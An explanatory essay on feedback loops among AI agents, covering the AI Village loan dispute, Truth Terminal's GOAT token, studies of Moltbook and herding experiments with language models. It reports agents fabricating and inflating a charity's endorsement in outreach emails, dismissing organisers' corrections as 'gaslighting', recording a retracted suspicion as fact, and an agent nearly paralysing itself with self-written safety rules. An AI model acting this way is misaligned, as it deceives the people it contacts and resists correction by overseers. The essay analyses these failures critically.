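The dispute looks different from the creditor's side. The borrower had taken the loan, promised to repay it, lost much of it on matches it had misremembered, and then refused to pay. A lender in that position could sincerely call this a "scam", though the word was hostile. One user offered to cover the shortfall and the interest, and others suggested ways for the borrower to profit by repaying.

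The agents went wrong when they widened the category of threats to "All pressure from loan campaign", which covered the thief, the creditor and anyone who politely pointed out that the loan was due. After the break-in, a rule against sending mana on unverified instructions would have protected the account and still allowed a payment to the known creditor. According to floomf2653, the wellbeing agent made two main errors. It did not separate hostile pressure from fair pressure, and it never considered that the messenger might simply have been confused. The agents had recently helped another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had mistaken its trouble with a computer interface for a threat. The messenger needed the same kind of help, but its mistake matched the pattern that the wellbeing agent was already tracking.

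The wellbeing agent remained fond of patterns after the dispute. According to AI Digest's summary, it began turning research papers into numbered patterns and had reached 81,364 by 6 November. That month it judged the first 200 more valuable than the 81,000 that followed. According to the summary, the agent is careful about small facts and readily retracts errors, but has trouble asking whether a whole line of work makes sense. This fits its behaviour in August, when it recorded who had written and at what minute but misjudged why.

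### How a rejection became an endorsement

The loan dispute involved a real injury, unlike an earlier case in which a false claim grew out of two polite refusals. In 2025 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty, and Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Tekofsky reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, promoting this tool and a puzzle game from another project. They invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

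One charity, Heifer International, answered about the benefits tool. Two of its representatives wrote separately to two of the agents, and both declined. Claude Opus 4.1 understood the reply it received correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof".

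The agents then repeated the claim in dozens of emails and increasingly exaggerated it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer had found the tool valuable, and then that Heifer had tested how fast it loaded, though o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it. Even Opus 4.1, which had itself received a refusal, eventually described it as a tool Heifer was "deploying globally". Kozobarich quotes an email claiming that the charity's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90 per cent.

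The claim persisted partly because the agents stored it in memory. Kozobarich reports that they recorded the supposed endorsement as something to include in all future outreach. Tekofsky looked at Opus 4.1's memory and found both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. The agent therefore had the correction in front of it each time it wrote an email, but the claim was more useful for persuading people.

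Sonnet 4.5's misreading cannot be the whole cause, because the emails about the puzzle game involved no such mistake and still became false. Most of the agents began accurately, but after five to ten emails they were inventing users and testimonials. If the wish to persuade were the only cause, the first email should have been about as inflated as the tenth. The drift suggests that the agents were building on what they had already written, although nobody counted the false claims in each email. Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made up very similar claims, and Tekofsky thinks they did so independently. Related models with the same aim may have made the same mistakes without copying each other.

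The outcome also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each sent seven emails, but Gemini's were all truthful, while GPT-5 made up endorsements. People did almost nothing to damp the loop, because most of the emails went to addresses that did not exist and none of the rest drew a reply that challenged the claim. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

### The document that did not exist

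Kozobarich describes another incident in which people did step in, with little effect. The agents became convinced that a document existed and spent a day looking for it. When the organisers told them there was no such document, the agents called this gaslighting.

The agents had some evidence, since their logs recorded a long search and many discussions of the document, and several agents remembered it. But all of this evidence came from the original mistake. The search showed only that the agents believed there was something to find, and ten agents who learned of the document from one another are no more reliable as witnesses than the first. The people who corrected them were in a better position to know, but the agents weighed the correction against a day's worth of their own records.

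One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village, in which it called the incident "formative" and praised the agents for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements". An agent that learns about the episode from this history will see the false belief presented as courage, and may be slower to accept the next correction.

Agents can also accept a correction and later lose it. In a game that Kozobarich followed, each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and anyone who rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in shared computer code. After one player, which ran on Anthropic's coding software, Claude Code, had a technical failure, the agents voted it out. The next day an organiser confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand. One of them later recorded the original suspicion in its memory as fact, writing that the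 player had been "falsely claiming platform issues" and leaving out the correction.

### Why correction can fail

An agent can weigh a correction and still reject it. Suppose the borrower thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an organised attack, or odds of 1 to 4. A request for repayment should not change those odds if an ordinary creditor is as likely to send one as an attacker is. But if the borrower wrongly assumes that an attacker is twice as likely to send one, each request doubles the odds of an attack.

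Now suppose someone trustworthy explains that there is no attack, and the explanation is strong enough evidence to divide the odds of an attack by 20. This number is also invented.

| Messages so far | Belief in an attack | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 89% | 29% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 93% |

A correction that would settle the matter after five messages has little effect after ten. If the borrower counts the correction as more pressure, a correction after five messages instead raises its belief that it is under attack from 89 to 94 per cent.

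The calculation also wrongly treats the messages as independent. Dozens of people were reacting to the same loan, the same deadline and the same market, so all their messages together gave little more evidence about whether there was an attack than a single message did. A memory file makes this dependence hard to see, because a list of 66 instances looks like 66 separate pieces of evidence.

Kozobarich concludes that agents need to treat human input as authority rather than as a signal they can contest. That would have worked for the missing document, because the organisers knew the truth and the agents knew who the organisers were. It would have been dangerous in the loan dispute, where an agent that obeyed anyone would have handed over its whole balance in response to a relayed request. On Discord, an agent had conceded far too much to a stranger who made it feel responsible for a wrong.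 Authority has to belong to particular people whom the agent can identify, and it cannot settle a dispute if none of those people step in.

Corrections do sometimes last. Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also trying to make mana. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how it turned down a loan from a Manifold user and wrote itself so many safety rules that it almost stopped trading. An organiser pointed this out, and then so did someone else, whose message even came through another agent. Sol replied that its own rules had caused "goal-defeating paralysis", made 16 trades that afternoon, and did not relapse. This correction was perhaps easier to accept because Sol could check it against its own rules and did not have to give up a belief that it was under attack.

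The borrower eventually gave a plain account too. After the goal ended, the organisers set aside time for reflection, and the agent checked the Village's history instead of relying on its memory. It wrote that it had promised to repay on 5 August, refused on 7 August because repayment contradicted its goal, and bet against its own repayment for profit.

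## Public agents and their audiences: Truth Terminal and Moltbook

The borrower in the AI Village had an audience of a few dozen people with a stake in one loan. Truth Terminal, a bot that posted on X in 2024, had a much larger audience, and some of its followers made money from what it wrote. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew worldwide attention within days of opening in January 2026. Early accounts of Truth Terminal and Moltbook gave the agents most of the credit, although people took part at nearly every step.

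### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

In March 2024 the researcher Andy Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other without end. One of their conversations produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet. According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin*, Ayrey then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model called Truth Terminal, which often wrote about this religion on X. In July the investor Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000 after an exchange on X. Three months later, a stranger turned one of its jokes into a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value depends mostly on hype.

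| Date in 2024 | Event | Token's market value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October | The bot promises to keep writing about "Goatseus Maximus" until it exists. Someone issues a token of that name, GOAT, for under $2, and X users reply to the bot with its address | – |
| Before the posts of 11 October | Traders are already buying | Just over $1.8 million |
| 11 October | The bot endorses the token | – |
| 16 October | The bot is still promoting GOAT | $300 million |
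| Little more than a week after the launch | The memecoin community keeps investing | Over $500 million |

The last figure comes from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) and the other values from CoinDesk. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so people may have spent far less than $300 million. The token's market value rose about 167-fold in five days, from $1.8 million to $300 million, which means it doubled about every 16 hours. At that pace, it would have passed $2 billion in two more days, so growth had already slowed by the time it reached $500 million.

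The order of events is well documented, but the evidence that each step caused the next is stronger for some steps than for others. The posts clearly led to the token, since whoever made it took the name from them. The replies probably led to the endorsement, because the bot could hardly have endorsed a token it had never come across. According to the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), an anonymous account with few followers sent the bot a link on 10 October.

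It is much harder to say how far the endorsement raised the price. GOAT had already gone from almost nothing to $1.8 million, perhaps because traders were betting that the bot would notice it. After the endorsement, press coverage, the story of Andreessen's grant and the rising price all gave people reasons to buy.

GOAT's holders kept the feedback loop going by tagging the bot, which acknowledged their posts and wrote more about GOAT. Communities behind other tokens then sent the bot's wallet hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of their own tokens, hoping it would promote them too. When CoinDesk reported this, the bot had still promoted only GOAT, so the gifts had not created the feedback loop the donors hoped for.

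Ayrey was also part of the feedback loop. He said in July that he approved the bot's posts before publication, although its thinking and replies were its own. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the Collective Intelligence Project, he describes choosing among branches of the bot's output and steering towards "branches of novelty". Someone who selects for novelty will tend to approve the posts that attract the most attention, even without thinking about the token's price. Ayrey could also have damped the loop by rejecting posts about the token.

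He held some GOAT, but said he had kept the amount low so that greed would not affect his judgement, and that he had no part in creating the token. He later called the episode a lesson in the risks of "unsupervised infinite idea generation", although he had approved the bot's posts.

### A network for agents whose owners could prompt them

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with his own OpenClaw agent. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that five days after he began, the site claimed 1.5 million agents and just over 124,000 posts. By those figures, more than nine in ten agents had never posted, even if every post came from a different agent.

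Agents on Moltbook appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and plan a secret language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that screenshots of these posts spread quickly and that a related memecoin rose by 1,800 per cent. According to Li, the security company Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database open and that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Li also cites reporters at 404 Media, who found that the same flaw let people post as any agent.

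Owners could also influence their agents in more ordinary ways, by prompting an agent to post about a particular subject or by writing its personality into a file and letting it run. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to "a programmable persona", and notes that some owners direct their agents precisely while others give them a lot of latitude.

These facts suggest a loop in which a dramatic post appears, a screenshot of it goes viral, people get excited, and more of them set up agents or prompt the ones they have to write something equally dramatic. It is a plausible story, but researchers have measured little of it:

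- **From posts to screenshots.** Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Some of the excitement therefore did not need an agent at all.
- **From screenshots to excitement.** Famous people reacted publicly, but none of the studies of Moltbook counts how often people shared each screenshot.
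- **From excitement to prompting.** Activity soared while the platform was in the news, reaching nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Nobody has records of owners' prompts, so this could reflect new agents running on timers as easily as excited owners.
- **From prompting to posts.** Li tried to measure this one by looking at when agents posted.

### What the timing of posts can reveal

Li's method depends on the heartbeat, OpenClaw's timer for waking agents. An agent woken only by its timer should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person might prompt an agent at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the gaps between successive posts. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, while gaps of half an hour, 1, 2 and 20 hours give one well above 1.

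Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days and classified every agent with at least five posts. Li left out comments because agents often write them in reaction to others.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Running on a schedule | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 5,387 | 54.8% |

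Only 9,838 agents had enough posts to classify, so the scheduled group is 2.7 per cent of all the agents Li observed and the human-influenced group is 9.6 per cent. More than four-fifths of the agents are in neither group.

Li had no list of agents known to be running alone, so he needed another way to check the labels. After Wiz found the open database, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concluded that agents under active human control returned first, as expected if irregular timing is a sign of an attentive owner.

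### Why irregular timing need not mean a human

Chance can also produce irregular posting. If an agent is equally likely to post at any moment, regardless of its earlier posts, the gaps between posts follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The coefficient of variation is then 1, which is Li's threshold for human influence. Over a long enough record, nearly half of such agents would exceed the threshold without anyone prompting them.

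Short records can cause the opposite error, making agents that post at random look scheduled. An agent with the minimum of five posts has only four gaps between them. If it posts at random, its coefficient will fall below 0.5 between 13 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. That is uncomfortably close to the 15.3 per cent that Li classified as scheduled, though this error becomes less likely as an agent posts more.

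Even a perfectly regular timer can produce irregular posts, because an agent that wakes up does not have to write anything. Suppose it wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time. The number of intervals between posts then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient is

√(1 − p).

The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts on half of its checks has a coefficient of 0.71, so it counts as unclear even though no person has intervened.

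The timer may also have changed. Li describes a check every four hours or more, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes Moltbook instructions that call for one every 30 minutes. It also reports six changes to the platform's instruction files between late January and early March. Li would count an agent as human-influenced if it posted every four hours for one week and every half hour for the next. Most of its gaps would be short and a few would be eight times longer, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.24.

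Zerhoudi and colleagues also looked at the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, with coefficients well above 0.7, yet were plainly automated. Most waited less than four minutes between actions, and one had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The gaps were very uneven because the agents worked in bursts. These figures include comments as well as posts, so they are not directly comparable with Li's, but they show that a script's timing can look far more erratic than a person's.

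Li's data contain a similar case. Four accounts wrote about 32 per cent of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Someone had presumably set up the scripts on purpose, so the comments were both automated and influenced by a person. An owner could also tell an agent to claim to be conscious and leave it running on a timer, and Li's method would classify its posts as autonomous.

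### Problems with the shutdown test

The shutdown affects the measure it is meant to check, so it is not fully independent evidence. An agent that posted every four hours for a fortnight, except during the 44-hour outage, would have about 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44, giving a coefficient of about 1.02. The outage has a larger effect on a shorter history, and eleven four-hour gaps plus the long one give a coefficient of about 1.5. Li describes discarding gaps of under a second but no correction for the outage. Without one, the method would classify an agent as human-influenced even if it posted exactly every four hours whenever the site was running.

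The same problem affects the agents that came back quickly. Any agent that posted both before the shutdown and within six hours of the restart has the long gap in its record. Many of the 87.7 per cent may count as irregular for that reason alone. The gap could also help explain why Li found much more regular posting over short periods. In the three days after the restart, 47.9 per cent of active agents looked autonomous, and between 7 and 10 February 39.3 per cent did. Li's explanation, which may also be true, is that agents that seem regular for a few days become less so over a longer period.

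Several of the paper's figures also need reconciling. Li gives the overall share of irregular agents as 54.8 per cent in the main results but 36.9 per cent in the shutdown test. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier ten-day analysis, which found less human influence. Using 54.8 per cent would reduce the gap between the early returners and agents overall from about 51 percentage points to about 33.

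Li also gives two opposite accounts of the restart. In one, human-influenced agents came back first because their owners had to log in again. In the other, timer-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the owners returned. The first six hours could have differed from the next three days, but the two explanations cannot both be right about who needed to log in.

The length of the shutdown is uncertain too. Li gives it as 44 hours but uses start and end times that are about 68 hours apart, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February. A start on 1 February, a date that also appears in the paper, would give 44 hours. If that date is right, Li's comparison of posts before and after the shutdown leaves out the last full day before it, when the platform was at the height of its fame. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that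 errors may remain.

### Where the viral themes came from

For each of six themes, Li found the first post containing certain keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Started by people |
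| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Started by people |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Started by people |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Started by people |
| "My human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six themes had a first author who clearly posted at regular intervals, although the timing of two could not be classified. Li concluded that people had probably started a theme if its first author posted irregularly or its share of posts fell by more than half. Hostility to humans met only the second criterion, falling from 0.43 per cent of posts to 0.06 per cent.

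The phrase "my human" shows why the fall is weak evidence. The phrase appeared in the platform's own instructions, so agents could pick it up without prompting from their owners, yet it declined more than the themes of consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency. Li attributes this to a disruption of the platform's suggestions. A simpler explanation is that all six themes were popular in the opening days and became less common as the novelty wore off.

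The same instructions suggested that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Thousands of agents with similar training could each have responded by writing about consciousness, even if none of them had seen the first post on the subject. The keywords for this theme included "awareness" and "existence", which also appear in posts about other things.

Better evidence of human involvement comes from outside the timing data. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people exploiting the site's weak security had staged a famous post in which an agent called for a secret language. By Li's method, this same theme showed the weakest signs of human influence. The broad claim that people were behind much of what went viral is probably right, but the evidence for it is mainly Stewart's tracing, the open database and the staged post. The share of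 agents with irregular timing adds little support.

### What happened further down a thread

The screenshots made it look as if agents were egging each other on in long exchanges. In Li's data, however, 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post and only 6.2 per cent replied to another comment. Each comment therefore drew about 0.06 further comments on average, a gain so low that a chain of replies dies out almost at once. The sample covers only 11.6 per cent of the comments from those two weeks and favours busy posts, so the figure may be off, but it would have to be about sixteen times larger to reach one, the level below which reply chains die out.

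Li also calculated that content passed down a reply chain had a half-life of 0.58 steps in threads started by human-influenced agents and 0.72 steps in threads started by autonomous ones. Li takes this as a sign that conversation between AI systems has an "intrinsic forgetting mechanism", in which a person's influence fades especially fast.

The half-lives describe the length of messages, which is a poor substitute for influence. Li fitted the curve

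y = a·e^(−λd) + c

to the average number of words at each depth d in the 267 threads where someone had replied to a comment. The half-life is ln 2/λ. In the human-influenced threads, posts averaged 119 words, direct replies 65, and replies to those 16. In the autonomous threads the averages were 67, 68 and 38.

A half-life of 0.72 steps means that the part of the length above the floor, c, should shrink by 62 per cent at each step, but in the autonomous threads the average length grew slightly at the first step. Replies also tend to be shorter than posts whether or not they preserve an idea. A two-word reply that agrees with a false claim carries it further than a long reply about something else. Researchers would have to follow a particular claim or attitude down the chain to find the half-life of an influence.

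### Whether agents responded to votes and to each other

A loop between agents would also require them to change in response to one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* by dividing each agent's posts into groups of, for example, ten. In each group, they selected the 30 per cent of posts with the highest vote scores and the 30 per cent with the lowest, and used a language model to represent each post's meaning as a list of numbers. They then measured whether the agent's next group of posts moved closer in meaning to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled scores.

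The real and shuffled results were almost identical, with averages near zero. Agents generally did not start writing more like their popular posts, and conversation did not make them more like each other. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts (the next twenty, for example) were on average no more similar to that post than its earlier ones.

One weakness of the voting test is that agents had few votes to learn from. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9 per cent of Moltbook posts received no upvotes and 99.1 per cent received no downvotes. In many groups of ten, the "best" and "worst" posts must have had the same or nearly the same score. In the test, agents barely responded to the feedback they got, but they might respond more to clearer feedback.

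*MoltNet* (2026), which used a month of data on 148,000 agents, reaches a partly different conclusion. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then drifted away from the personality their owners had given them. Early hostile comments made later comments in a thread more hostile, although agents usually dropped out of a quarrel instead of escalating it. The two studies are compatible on the main point, since an agent can post more often without writing more like its popular posts. The drift is harder to reconcile with the first study's finding that active agents changed very little.

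The increase in posting could also come from owners. Someone whose agent has just written a popular post might well prompt it to write again, and the data would look the same. These data are about as close as anyone has come to measuring whether excitement leads owners to prompt their agents, but they cannot show whether the owner or the agent caused the increase.

Agents responded far more clearly to their instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until Moltbook put it into the checklist that agents followed at every heartbeat. They trace the largest swings in activity to changes like this, including a surge to 148,897 posts a day in mid-February and a fall by half after 1 March. A chart of posts per day could therefore look like a runaway loop even though the swings came mostly from edits to a file that thousands of agents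 were reading.

### How inert agents can form a human-looking crowd

Over a longer period, Moltbook as a whole resembled a human social network in several ways. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents, from the launch to 6 October 2026. Most posts attracted almost no discussion, while a few attracted an enormous amount. The rate of new comments was roughly inversely proportional to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post received them about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Earlier researchers had found similar patterns on Reddit and Twitter.

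This can be true even if no agent learns anything. Suppose every agent comments on whatever post is at the top of the feed, and the feed puts the post with the most comments at the top. One post will collect nearly all the comments, even though only the feed changes and each agent behaves the same way throughout. Li, Li and Zhou tested whether individual agents changed, whereas De Marzo and colleagues measured how attention was distributed among posts.

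A separate case supports this explanation. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of agents that began using a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory, so it could not adapt over days. Simple models in which agents copied what the wiki showed them reproduced the large differences in how many agents met on each page. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) warns that such patterns "are not specific to human interaction" and can arise from general properties of networks.

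A human-looking distribution is therefore weak evidence of human-like social influence. The distribution also depends on which posts researchers include. De Marzo and colleagues removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. These made up only 0.8 per cent of posts but held about half of the stored comments.

The agents differed most clearly from people in how they voted. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has only about six times as many (upvotes grow with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79). Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the agents' checklist told them to comment but did not originally tell them to vote. That would explain why votes were scarce, but not why larger discussions had fewer upvotes per comment, and De Marzo and colleagues do not settle the cause.

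### What became of Moltbook

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research unit. By then most of the early agents had become inactive. Of those that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 per cent showed no activity in the last two days of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which ended on 9 March.

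According to De Marzo and colleagues, the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and has since fallen more than tenfold. In early October, only a few dozen new agents were joining each day. This decline would be expected if the activity was mainly a response to the launch and the news about it, but a loop of excitement and prompting that ran out of interested people could produce the same counts.

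Moltbook was still receiving about 10,000 posts a day in October. Some may have come from agents that keep posting on a timer long after their owners stopped reading.

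## Imitation in groups of models and in mixed groups

Moltbook opened only once, so nobody can tell whether other posts would have gone viral if the first few agents had written about something else. In an experiment, researchers can start the same situation many times and compare the outcomes. They have done this with people, with language models and, on a smaller scale, with groups that contain both. The results are evidence about whether people make a feedback loop more or less stable.

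Most of these experiments are about imitation. A cascade is a series of choices in which each person or model copies earlier choices, so an early accident can decide the outcome.

### Parallel worlds of music

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran an experiment, known as Music Lab, on a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors picked songs by name, rated each one while it played, and could then download it. The site assigned visitors at random to separate "worlds". In the independent world, they saw only the names of the songs and bands. In eight influence worlds, they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and visitors could not see the counts from other worlds.

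The researchers ran two versions. In one, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, the influence worlds listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

Choices in the independent world show how appealing each song is without imitation, and differences among the eight copies show how much depends on luck. If the same song wins in every world, the visitors may share a taste, and there need not have been a cascade. If different songs win even though the songs and the kind of visitor are the same, the early choices must have affected which song won.

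Downloads were more unequal in all the influence worlds than in the independent ones, and a song's success varied more from world to world. Both effects were larger when the site ranked songs by downloads. Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and colleagues also point out that anyone who sees only one world can be misled, because its visitors seem to agree about music and so the winner looks predictable in hindsight.

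### The same design with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each.

Every agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. Each agent read the titles of 48 songs, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. The researchers generated new songs so that the models could not have learned from their training data which ones were popular. In eight of the influence worlds, agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, but the titles were in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the titles were also sorted by popularity (strong influence). Agents acted one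 at a time and exchanged no messages, so earlier agents could influence later ones only through the counts and the order of the titles.

The measures are based on a song's market share, which is its fraction of all recommendations in a world. Song i has share p_w(i) in influence world w and p_ind(i) in the independent world.

Divergence measures how far a world has moved from independent choices:

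D_w = Σ p_w(i) · ln(p_w(i)/p_ind(i)),

where the sum runs over all 48 songs. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Bos and Bosi used for distorted beliefs. Before calculating it, the researchers add half a recommendation to every song, because a song with no recommendations in the independent world could otherwise make the result infinite. For a sense of scale, suppose all 48 songs were equally popular in the independent world, and an influence world spread its recommendations evenly over only ten of them. Its divergence would be ln(48/10), or about 1.57.

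Unpredictability measures how much the eight worlds of one type differ from each other. For each song, the researchers average the absolute difference in market share over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then average over the songs:

U = (1/48) · Σ_i (1/28) · Σ_(j<k) |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|.

U is easier to interpret when multiplied by 24. The result is the average fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to move to other songs for that world to match another.

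Self-correction measures whether later choices return towards independent ones. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compare each half's ranking of the songs with the independent ranking. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two rank correlations, self-correction is

Δρ = ρ₂ − ρ₁,

and a positive value means that the later agents chose more like agents who could not see the counts.

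### How strongly the models followed each other

The counts changed the outcome for every model. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The multiple fell because ranking the list affected people more than it affected the models. Ranking raised the models' divergence by about 65 per cent, so the human figure must have risen roughly 3.7-fold.

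Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were less susceptible to influence. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far.

The worlds also ended up very different from each other. For the eight non-reasoning models, unpredictability averaged 0.0292 under strong influence and 0.0029 when agents chose independently. Matching one world to another under strong influence would therefore mean moving about 70 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 7 per cent for two groups of independent agents. These models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were on average only slightly more unpredictable than people,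 and three were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether a song's later popularity followed its independent appeal or the choices of the first 30 agents. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Choosers | Independent appeal, weak influence | Independent appeal, strong influence | First 30 choosers, weak influence | First 30 choosers, strong influence |
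|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The columns on independent appeal compare a song's final share with its share in the independent world, and the columns on the first 30 choosers compare their choices with everyone else's. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices matched the later ones almost perfectly (0.998 before rounding). The evidence for imitation is a high match with early choosers combined with a low match with independent appeal, and GPT-5 mostly lacks this combination. A high match with early choosers is not enough on its own, because if a model has firm tastes, the choices of the first 30 copies would predict those of the next 690 even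 if no copy saw a count.

Models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of capability, were less susceptible to influence. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, although the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the high scorers were also reasoning models, and a sample of 13 models is too small to separate the effect of general capability from that of reasoning before answering. Stronger models have appeared since, and the trend suggests that they would herd less on this task. However, the agents only had to pick songs, and Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, arguments between agents or rewards for conformity could make imitation stronger again.

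### Whether the cascades corrected themselves

In Music Lab, human cascades nearly always moved back towards independent tastes. The match with the independent ranking improved in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. On average, it rose from 0.633 in the earlier half to 0.773 in the later half under weak influence, and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Reasoning models strayed less to begin with, but they did not reliably move back either.

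Unpredictability generally levelled off or fell as recommendations accumulated, rather than growing endlessly as the word "runaway" in the paper's title suggests. The worlds separated early and then stayed apart, like a saturated feedback loop that can settle in any of several states.

A simple model shows why correction can be so slow. Suppose the next recommendation goes to a song with probability

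(1 − w)·q + w·s,

where q is the song's independent appeal, s is its share of the recommendations so far, and w is the weight that choosers give to popularity. If luck has put the song's share above its appeal by some amount, the next chooser's probability is higher by w times that amount, so w acts as the loop gain. As the total number of recommendations grows from N₀ to N, the average remaining lead shrinks by the factor

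(N₀/N)^(1−w).

A lead that the first 30 agents created shrinks to 20 per cent of its size by the 720th agent when w = 0.5, but only to 73 per cent when w = 0.9. Both gains are below one, so the lead would eventually shrink towards zero in both worlds. Correction is slow because the running total includes every past choice, so each new choice is a smaller part of it. For the lead to halve, the total number of recommendations must grow fourfold in the first world and 1,024-fold in the second. A change near zero over 720 agents could therefore come from a loop that corrects very slowly. Hashemi and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out correction over a longer run.

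A song's lead grows if choosers respond more than proportionally to its popularity. Suppose two songs are equally appealing and each chooser favours them in proportion to the square of their share of past recommendations. A song with 55 per cent of past recommendations then gets about 60 per cent of new ones. Ranked lists can have this effect, because a small lead moves a song to the top, where more choosers notice it.

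### Why the human benchmark is rough

The human figures come from Music Lab itself, which differed from the model experiment in ways that affect the comparison. Visitors to Music Lab heard the songs, while the models read lyrics. Someone who hears a song probably learns more about whether they like it than a model learns from the lyrics, so the models may have had more reason to rely on the counts. Visitors also downloaded songs for themselves, whereas the models recommended songs to others, a task that invites thinking about what other people like.

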